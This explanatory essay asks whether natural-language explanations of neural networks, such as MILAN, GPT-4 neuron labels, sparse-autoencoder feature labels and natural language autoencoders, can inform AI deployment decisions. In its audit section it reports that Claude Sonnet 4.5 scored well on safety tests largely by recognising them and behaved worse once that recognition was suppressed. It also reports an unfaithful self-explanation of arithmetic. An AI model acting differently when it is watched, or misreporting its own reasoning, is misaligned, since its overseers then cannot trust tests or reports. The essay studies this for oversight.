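# Whether natural language explanations of neural networks can inform deployment decisions

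## What it means for an explanation to inform a deployment decision

A natural language explanation of a neural network states in ordinary sentences what the network detects, represents or does, or why. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* (January 2022), MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas said that the "ultimate test" of an explanation technique is whether people who have it "make better decisions about when and how to deploy AI systems". Andreas added that the field was "still a long way off" from achieving that in general. Andreas was the senior author on MILAN, a system that writes short English labels for the individual parts of image-recognition networks.

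A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, adopt, rely on, repair or withdraw an AI system, or to use it for some tasks and not others. An explanation passes Andreas's test only if it changes that decision. It fails if a developer finds it convincing but would have released the model anyway. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition when it defines an action as a human decision, made in response to a finding about a model, that "would not have been taken otherwise".

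### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from earlier in the network, combines them according to weights, and passes on a single number. The first numbers represent the network's input, such as the pixels of an image or, in a language model, tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good, so the people who build a network can have every number in it and still not know how it works.

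An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A language model produces an activation for each token at each layer, and each activation may be thousands of numbers long.

The obvious way to interpret a network is to collect the inputs that give a neuron a high output and describe what they have in common. Sometimes this works very well. Evan Hernandez, MILAN's lead author, described a neuron for the left side of ears on German shepherds. But many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, gave the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons.

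Researchers who accept this account train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to untangle the first network's activations. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, so it can involve every neuron in the layer a little. Many directions each match one recognisable concept, and researchers call these directions features. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training does not require this match. The SAE's score depends only on rebuilding activations from few directions, and a person or another model has to inspect each direction afterwards and name it.

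Researchers again disagree about whether SAEs are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that short descriptions fit neurons well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output, whereas most earlier work examined what activates it. It found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

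*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The number probably matters more than the share to anyone who hopes to judge a large model by reading neuron labels, because it determines how many labels they must read.

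### What a sentence can explain, and who has to decide

Some explanations are about a component of the network, as when MILAN labels one neuron a detector of fox ears. The label is meant to hold for every image. Others describe one activation, which is the state of the network at a single layer while it handles a single piece of input. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, write these descriptions. An explanation can also be about a single answer, such as why the model rejected a particular loan application, or about a pattern of behaviour over many inputs, such as a habit of agreeing with what the user has just claimed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call explanations of one decision local and explanations of general patterns global. They suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision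 and global ones to look for bias.

Deployment decisions are about how a network behaves, so only a statement about behaviour can inform one directly. Someone who learns that a neuron detects faces still has to find out whether the network's outputs depend on that neuron, and then whether that dependence matters for the intended use. Even if the neuron does detect faces, the answer to either question may be no.

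The people making these decisions also differ in how much access and time they have. A developer chooses whether to release a model, hold it back or repair it, and can spend weeks examining its activations. A deployer, meaning an organisation that adopts the model, chooses whether to use it and for which tasks. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need the weights and activations, which a deployer renting access to a proprietary model usually cannot see. A user must decide whether to accept a single answer, perhaps within a minute at a patient's bedside. Labels for neurons are little help to that user, who needs a reason in the vocabulary of the task.

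Some deployment decisions need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that explanation is unnecessary when errors have no serious consequences or when long use has shown that a system works, and they give sorting letters by postal code as an example. Explanation is needed when developers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, because a system that passes their tests could still fail in a situation they did not think to test.

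### Plausible, faithful and predictive

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Claude correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95 and, when asked how, describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers found that the network instead made a rough estimate of the sum, separately worked out the exact last digit, and combined the two. Claude's account is plausible because carrying the 1 would have given the same answer. The difference could matter to someone deciding whether to rely on Claude's arithmetic, because carrying works the same way for numbers of any length, while combining an estimate with a last digit may not.

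Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and reasons the judge takes to be the model's own. Reading the reasons more carefully would not help the judge, because human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

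One way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to change something inside the network and see how the output changes. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic's researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the network had used Texas as an intermediate step. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since a short account of a large calculation must leave things out. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs.

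Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. It is close to what a deployer wants, which is some idea of how the model will behave in new cases. An explanation may imply nothing about a new case, so *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores only the cases for which the explanation implies an answer, and counts how often that answer matches the model's.

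A high score can still mislead, because people may predict a model quite well with no explanation. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more accurately the same person or program predicts with the explanation than without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this by having a predictor guess twice. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question (a counterfactual), and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. It then guesses again with the explanation added. If accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, the uplift is two percentage points.

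Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran tests of this kind on 32 undergraduates, using one network that sorted film reviews and another that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The students predicted the networks' outputs after seeing examples without explanations, then again after seeing the same examples with explanations. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that nobody could score well by guessing the true answer. Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Of five explanation methods, only LIME, which lists the few input features that weigh most in an output, clearly raised accuracy on incomes, by 11 points. None clearly raised it on reviews. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them. These explanations were mostly lists of weights, rules and similar cases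 rather than prose, but there is little reason to think that fluent prose would make the ratings more trustworthy.

An explanation can also help users even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though they have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Real data show a somewhat similar effect. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged, with help from an AI, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit apparently did not depend on the highlights being true.

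### What an audit is worth

To find out whether an explanation is worth anything to a decision, one has to know what the choices are, what each would gain or lose, and what the decider would do without it. Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault. Shipping a sound model gains 10, shipping a faulty one loses 100, and holding the model back gives 0. Without further information, shipping is worth

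0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

so the developer holds back and gets 0. Now let an audit based on explanations flag 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, and let the developer ship only what passes. The expected value becomes

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 8.1 − 4 = 4.1.

A weaker audit that flags 15% of faulty models and 3% of sound ones brings it only to 0.23. Of a thousand such models, 900 would be sound.

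| Policy | Sound models shipped | Faulty models shipped | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | 900 | 100 | −1 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship what passes the weaker audit | 873 | 85 | 0.23 |
| Ship what passes the stronger audit | 810 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Ship what passes a perfect audit | 900 | 0 | 9 |

With these payoffs, shipping is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 9.1% (1 in 11). A pass from the stronger audit lowers that chance from 10% to 4.7%, well below the threshold, while a pass from the weaker audit lowers it to 8.9%, barely below. Yet a flag from the weaker audit is almost as strong evidence of a fault, since 36% of the models it flags are faulty, compared with 40% for the stronger audit. A developer who publishes only the cases in which an audit found something would therefore make the two audits look similar, even though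 the stronger one is worth nearly eighteen times as much.

An audit's value also depends on how likely the developer thinks a fault is beforehand. If only 1% of models were faulty, a flag from the stronger audit would raise the chance of a fault to 5.7%, which is still below the threshold for not shipping. The developer would ship either way, so the audit would be worth nothing, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

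Guo and colleagues give the general form of this calculation, in which the value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best policy that uses it minus the expected payoff of the best policy that does not. They also prove that if an explanation is computed from the input and the model's prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it. The value of such an explanation to real people therefore lies in helping them use information they already had but could not make sense of, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

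In one of their demonstrations, a language model stood in for the human auditor and had to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important SAE features carried nearly all the information needed for the task, but showing them to the stand-in raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing it five raised its accuracy by 4.

An audit that flags the same models as a cheaper method adds nothing. Suppose the developer already runs a behavioural test that flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, and so already has the value of 4.1. If a new audit flags exactly the same models, the value stays at 4.1 and the developer has paid for the audit. If the audit has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the test's, shipping only the models that pass both is worth 5.69. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent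 Decision-making* (2025) likewise defines the value of information as a gain over what the decision-maker already has. A new audit that finds no further faults could still add as much as 0.9 by clearing sound models that the behavioural test wrongly flagged.

Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another, and ask them to include simple alternatives such as prompting. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, likewise recommends trying the simplest methods first, and draws on an audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of the existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about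 8%. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know this, and the researchers learned it by examining the model's internals. But the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, despite all the research that had gone into them.

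## Labelling single neurons in words: MILAN and GPT-4

MILAN was the first system to write open-ended English descriptions of individual neurons. Earlier automatic methods matched each neuron to a fixed list of concepts, so they could find only what researchers had listed in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a neuron that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass alone, a concept that a list of objects and textures is unlikely to include.

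### How MILAN chooses a description

To label a neuron, MILAN runs thousands of images through the network and keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly. In each of those 15, it marks the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. MILAN uses no other information about the neuron.

MILAN learns to turn regions into words from examples written by people. Hernandez and colleagues collected regions for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks, and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe what each neuron's regions had in common. Three people described each neuron, and the researchers trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who has seen the set of regions E would write the description d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person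 would write d for an arbitrary neuron.

MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the regions:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The term log p(d | E) is high for descriptions that fit the regions. Subtracting log p(d) penalises descriptions that people would write for many neurons. Hernandez told MIT News that an image classifier has many neurons for dogs and parts of dogs, so "dog" would be accurate for a lot of them but not very informative.

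Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who see one neuron's regions write "dog" 20% of the time and "left ears of German shepherds" 8% of the time. Across all neurons, they write "dog" 5% of the time and the longer description 0.01% of the time.

| Description | Probability for this neuron | Probability for any neuron | PMI | PMI with a weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | −1.01 |
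| left ears of German shepherds | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 6.68 | −0.68 |

An ordinary captioning model would choose "dog" because it is the more likely description. PMI measures how much more likely a description becomes once the writer has seen the regions. "Dog" becomes four times as likely and the longer description becomes 800 times as likely, so ranking by PMI selects the longer one.

The full formula also penalised common words such as "the", which produced awkward English. Hernandez and colleagues therefore weakened the penalty by multiplying log p(d) by 0.2, and limited MILAN to at most 50 candidates to which the captioning model gave a high probability. With this weight, shown in the last column of the table, the longer description still scores slightly higher than "dog". If people were four times as likely to write "dog" for these regions as the longer description, instead of two and a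 half times, "dog" would score higher. Some of MILAN's labels were vague, such as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues connect these with visual concepts missing from the training data, though the weak penalty may have contributed.

MILAN was tested on networks it had not been trained on. Its labels were compared with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. On one classifier, MILAN scored 0.38, compared with 0.34 for captioning without the penalty and 0.24 for NetDissect, which picks labels from a fixed list. Across four classifiers, the penalty raised the score by between 0.01 and 0.08. MILAN also made plain mistakes, such as labelling a neuron for brass instruments as one for noodle dishes. It sometimes described the surroundings of a marked region instead of the region itself.

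### What MILAN's labels were used for

Hernandez and colleagues called this comparison a sanity check, and offered three applications as the real test.

They first asked which neurons matter most to accuracy. They labelled every neuron in ResNet18, a small image classifier, and then deleted neurons 2% at a time in an order based on the wording of their labels. One run, for instance, started with the neurons whose labels had the most adjectives. For comparison, they also deleted neurons in five random orders. Accuracy fell faster than in the random runs when they first deleted neurons whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they first deleted neurons whose labels joined unrelated things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

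An engineer could use this result to decide which neurons to cut from a model that has to run on a small device, though the paper does not report anyone doing so. The engineer could also delete each neuron in turn and measure the accuracy, which is more direct and requires no labels. Hernandez and colleagues compared their orderings only with random ones here, so the experiment does not show that labels would lead to better cuts than direct measurement.

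The second application was an audit. Other researchers had blurred every face in ImageNet, a standard collection of training photographs, to protect people's privacy, and had released classifiers trained on the blurred version. Hernandez and colleagues labelled neurons in 12 of these classifiers and in their ordinary counterparts, then inspected by hand every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces, only a third fewer. Several of those 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

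This audit could have informed a decision about whether blurring makes a model safe enough to release, but the models were already public, and the paper does not report that anyone withdrew or restricted them. It is not obvious that anyone should have, because blurring protects the particular people in the photographs, and a neuron that responds to women's faces in general does not reveal who those people were. The audit is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model trained on blurred photographs and assumes that it cannot treat people differently by sex or ethnicity, since the face neurons are a reason to doubt that assumption. To find out whether the model's answers depend on those neurons, the user would have to show it the same scene with different faces.

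The audit's neuron labels could show whether models trained on the blurred dataset responded to faces before any further training, which the behavioural evidence could not. The dataset's makers had found that these models could learn to classify facial attributes about as well as ordinary models, but they did so by training the models further on pictures of faces.

In the third application, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to repair a model. They trained a ResNet18 on ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the training pictures. The model was right on 58.8% of test pictures with a random name in the corner, compared with 69.9% when there was no text. MILAN gave 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined a label that mentioned text, words or letters. The researchers ranked those 300 by how much accuracy on ordinary pictures fell without each one, and deleted the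 least important first. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, a little under half of the 11.1-point drop caused by the text.

They also ran a comparison missing from their first application, in which they ranked all the neurons in the same way but ignored the labels. This raised accuracy by less than one point, so the labels accounted for most of the gain. They had used some misleading pictures to choose how many neurons to delete, but without these the gain was still 3.1 points.

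This is the only one of the three applications in which researchers changed a model because of its neurons' labels. However, they had built the model only for the experiment and planted the fault themselves. A developer unaware of the fault might still have noticed that almost a third of an object classifier's neurons were labelled as text detectors. If the developer already knew about the fault, they could have retrained the model on pictures without captions, but the paper does not compare this with the label-based repair.

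Fifteen images can fit several descriptions equally well, so a label based on them may be wrong about another image. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a vision method that tests the label by making new images that fit it and checking whether the neuron responds to them.

### Labelling GPT-2 with GPT-4

A neuron in a language model responds to text, which another language model can read. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their method has three steps:

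1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron fires strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the label and other passages without their activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. **Score.** A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and a bar marks the average over all tokens, the score is

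r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their size, so predictions that are all ten times too large still score 1. A major advantage of the method is that it needs no human descriptions to write or check a label.

OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, while over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, and the method worked less well on larger models. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, later sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160. A rule that ignored the labels and used only the order of the passages in OpenAI's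 files, where the five with the strongest activations come first, scored 0.227. The rule had information that is not in any label, so its higher score does not make the labels worthless, but it gives some idea of how low 0.160 is.

OpenAI hoped eventually to interpret its largest models to find safety problems before and after deployment, but said it was a long way from detecting something like dishonesty. The labelled model, GPT-2, was already four years old, so there was no release decision for the labels to inform. OpenAI also pointed out that the labels described only the text that makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on full stops might help capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. The label "fires on full stops" is true in both cases, but editing the neuron will have a different effect in each.

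### Testing the labels on new text and inside the network

The same kind of model that had written the labels also produced the scores, using only a few passages per neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels in two other ways. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, which favoured the method.

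The researchers first checked when each neuron fires. For every label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and wrote a sentence containing each. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fit the label. They checked these test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia. Within this top group, GPT-4's own scores did little to identify the more accurate labels, as the correlation between a label's GPT-4 score and its F1 score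 was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score so well and still be so inaccurate. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the label looks right. The error can show up only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

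1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%,

so 99.5% of the time the label gets a perfect score. This matters for safety audits, because a deployer is often worried about rare inputs, and a random sample will seldom include them.

The other test examined what the neuron does, using a method like Anthropic's swap of Texas for California inside Claude. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation on the 2023 sentence with its activation on the 2000 sentence should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

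Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which together made up 27% of all the labels. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, though number neurons did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words did much better in every case. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer.

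These results bear on one deployment decision, which is where to edit a model to repair it. A developer who followed GPT-4's labels would have done about as well by picking neurons at random, and much better by measuring activations. Huang and colleagues warned that anyone planning to make decisions from the labels should know this. Their finding is compatible with MILAN's successful repair, which was of a different kind. Deleting a neuron that detects text helps as long as the neuron passes on something harmful, whereas changing 2024 to 2001 works only if the neuron carries the year itself and no other neurons do.

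The labels were also hard to interpret. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Two people can agree that such a label is right and then make opposite predictions from it. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language or another precise notation might be better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly replaces free prose with a structured language.

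### Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features

While Huang and colleagues were testing neuron labels, much of the field was moving from neurons to SAE features and applying the explain-and-score method to them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded which features fired across 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed 40 short passages with the activating words marked to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a label. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels of this kind. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations", which contains the same troublesome word "related".

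Simulating an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tasks. In detection, a model is given a label and several passages and picks out the passages on which the feature fires. Given the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should pick a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those words fit the label. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so comparing the two scores gives some idea of what is wrong with the label.

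The choice of example passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, it wrote concise labels that missed many weaker cases. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. One made the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. To test labels for such features, the researchers switched each feature on, let the model write, and measured whether the label fitted the resulting text.

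Later methods extend both of Huang and colleagues' tests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has a language model write new text that fits a feature's concept, then checks whether the text activates the feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that scores a label both on what activates the feature and on which output words become more or less likely when the feature is stimulated. When a label fails, the agent uses the pattern of scores to decide what to repair. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a good description is accurate, faithful to the model's internal processing and understandable to people.

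The scores are less reliable than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two models while varying the text, the random choice of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. These choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did, although researchers often use the scores to compare SAE designs. Detection was the most stable measure, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Scores for individual features varied more than the averages, which stayed fairly steady. On most measures, the ten best-explained features had no reliable overlap between two random draws of passages from the same text. An auditor who can read only a few features and starts with the best-explained ones would therefore read a different set depending on the draw.

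Chen found another problem with how Neuronpedia builds its fuzzing tests. The false examples have more marked words than the true ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks, without the label, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over true and false examples) when given the number of marks in the false examples, and 90.5% when that number had to be inferred from the marks alone. Language models given the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen did not find that these models were exploiting the marks, but anyone who did not know that the test could be passed without a label would think 83.8% was a good score.

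Chen's results still show that the labels contain information, though much less than a perfect description would. On passages that Chen cut at random points to remove one such clue, predictions made from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. Chen also cites two studies in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights, or built from random directions, got label scores close to those of ordinary SAEs. This suggests that a feature can have a good label even if the model did not learn it.

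### The return to single neurons in late 2026

In autumn 2026 researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons had been a good unit to label all along. Cammarata, who had started the GPT-4 labelling project at OpenAI, recalls that about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer one depends on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the newer figure a rough guide. The change is still probably too large to be explained by definitions alone,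 and Cammarata credits newer models and better tools.

Tigges and colleagues tested labels for neurons in another Qwen model. AI agents wrote the labels after running experiments on each neuron, whereas GPT-4 had only read a few passages. A second model, given only the label, could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison for the reason Huang and colleagues gave, which is that random text rarely comes close to the concept. The labels were also good enough for a harder test, which was to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

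Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones predicted from the label alone. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the label has to be right where the network depends on the neuron. But the predicted activations still pass through the neuron's own outgoing connections, so a label can do well by describing when the neuron fires, even if it leaves out what the neuron does to the output.

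Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B for which that difference matters. It adds the name John to the model's output, both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic label, which describes what activates the neuron, does not mention John. A reader of the label would think the neuron had two unrelated functions, or would miss one of them, although its effect on the output is quite simple.

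Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tried using neurons for safety work. They chose each neuron by reading its automatic label, the passages that activated it most and the words it makes more likely. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A deployer who has examples of the harmful text would therefore usually be better off training a classifier, but neurons might work better against a new kind of harm for which there are no examples yet. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relies on unlearning before publishing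 a model's weights would have good reason to reconsider. The neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden, but the researchers did not rely on labels alone to interpret them.

### Why a true label may not predict the whole system

Even if every label is correct, a deployer could still be unable to tell from them what the system will do, because they leave out how the neurons' outputs combine. For example, two models that screen job applications for a hospital might each have a neuron correctly labelled "nursing experience" and another correctly labelled "gap in employment", and accept applicants whose total score is above zero. Nursing experience adds 2 in both models, but an employment gap adds nothing in the first and subtracts 3 in the second. A nurse who took two years off to raise a child would score 2 in the first model and be accepted, but score −1 in the second and be rejected.

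With two neurons, a developer could easily find the difference by reading the connections as well as the labels, but real behaviours involve many more neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 to control a single grammatical behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although most of those neurons have some recognisable connection with the fact. That is encouraging for anyone studying how models recall facts, but a hospital choosing a screening system would learn more, and sooner, by submitting the same application with and without the employment gap.

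Labels would be more useful to a deployer if they predicted failures that nobody had thought to test for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual inputs, such as attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, strings of nonsense and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The essay also proposes a simple test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. Many accurate labels would fail this test. For example, someone who can see the words "clean up" in a prompt learns nothing from being told that the "clean up" feature is active.

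## How natural language autoencoders turn activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are built to describe in text what a network was computing at a given moment, including anything it left out of its reply. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer needs this kind of description, because general labels for the model's neurons or features aren't enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method and applied it to three Claude models.

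Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description of it right or wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes an indirect test. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

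An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study (the target model). The target model does not change.

The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt to explain a vector. The researchers insert the activation at one point in that prompt, replacing the numbers for a word that would normally enter the network there. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, one token at a time, as a chatbot does. It chooses each token partly at random, so a second run on the same activation gives somewhat different text.

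The activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, which is about two thirds of the way through the model in most of the Claude experiments. It processes the explanation, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor is not given the original prompt, so anything it gets right about this particular activation has to come from the explanation.

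If h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

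FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always gives the average. Suppose this error is 0.8. An NLA with an error of 0.8 then has an FVE of 0, one with an error of 0.2 has an FVE of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and one with no error has an FVE of 1. The formula compares only activations, so an FVE of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the sentences in the text are true.

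### Warm start and reinforcement learning

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from two unmodified copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word.

The researchers began with a warm start on summaries. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read the passage and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses at what the target model represents, and the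 researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

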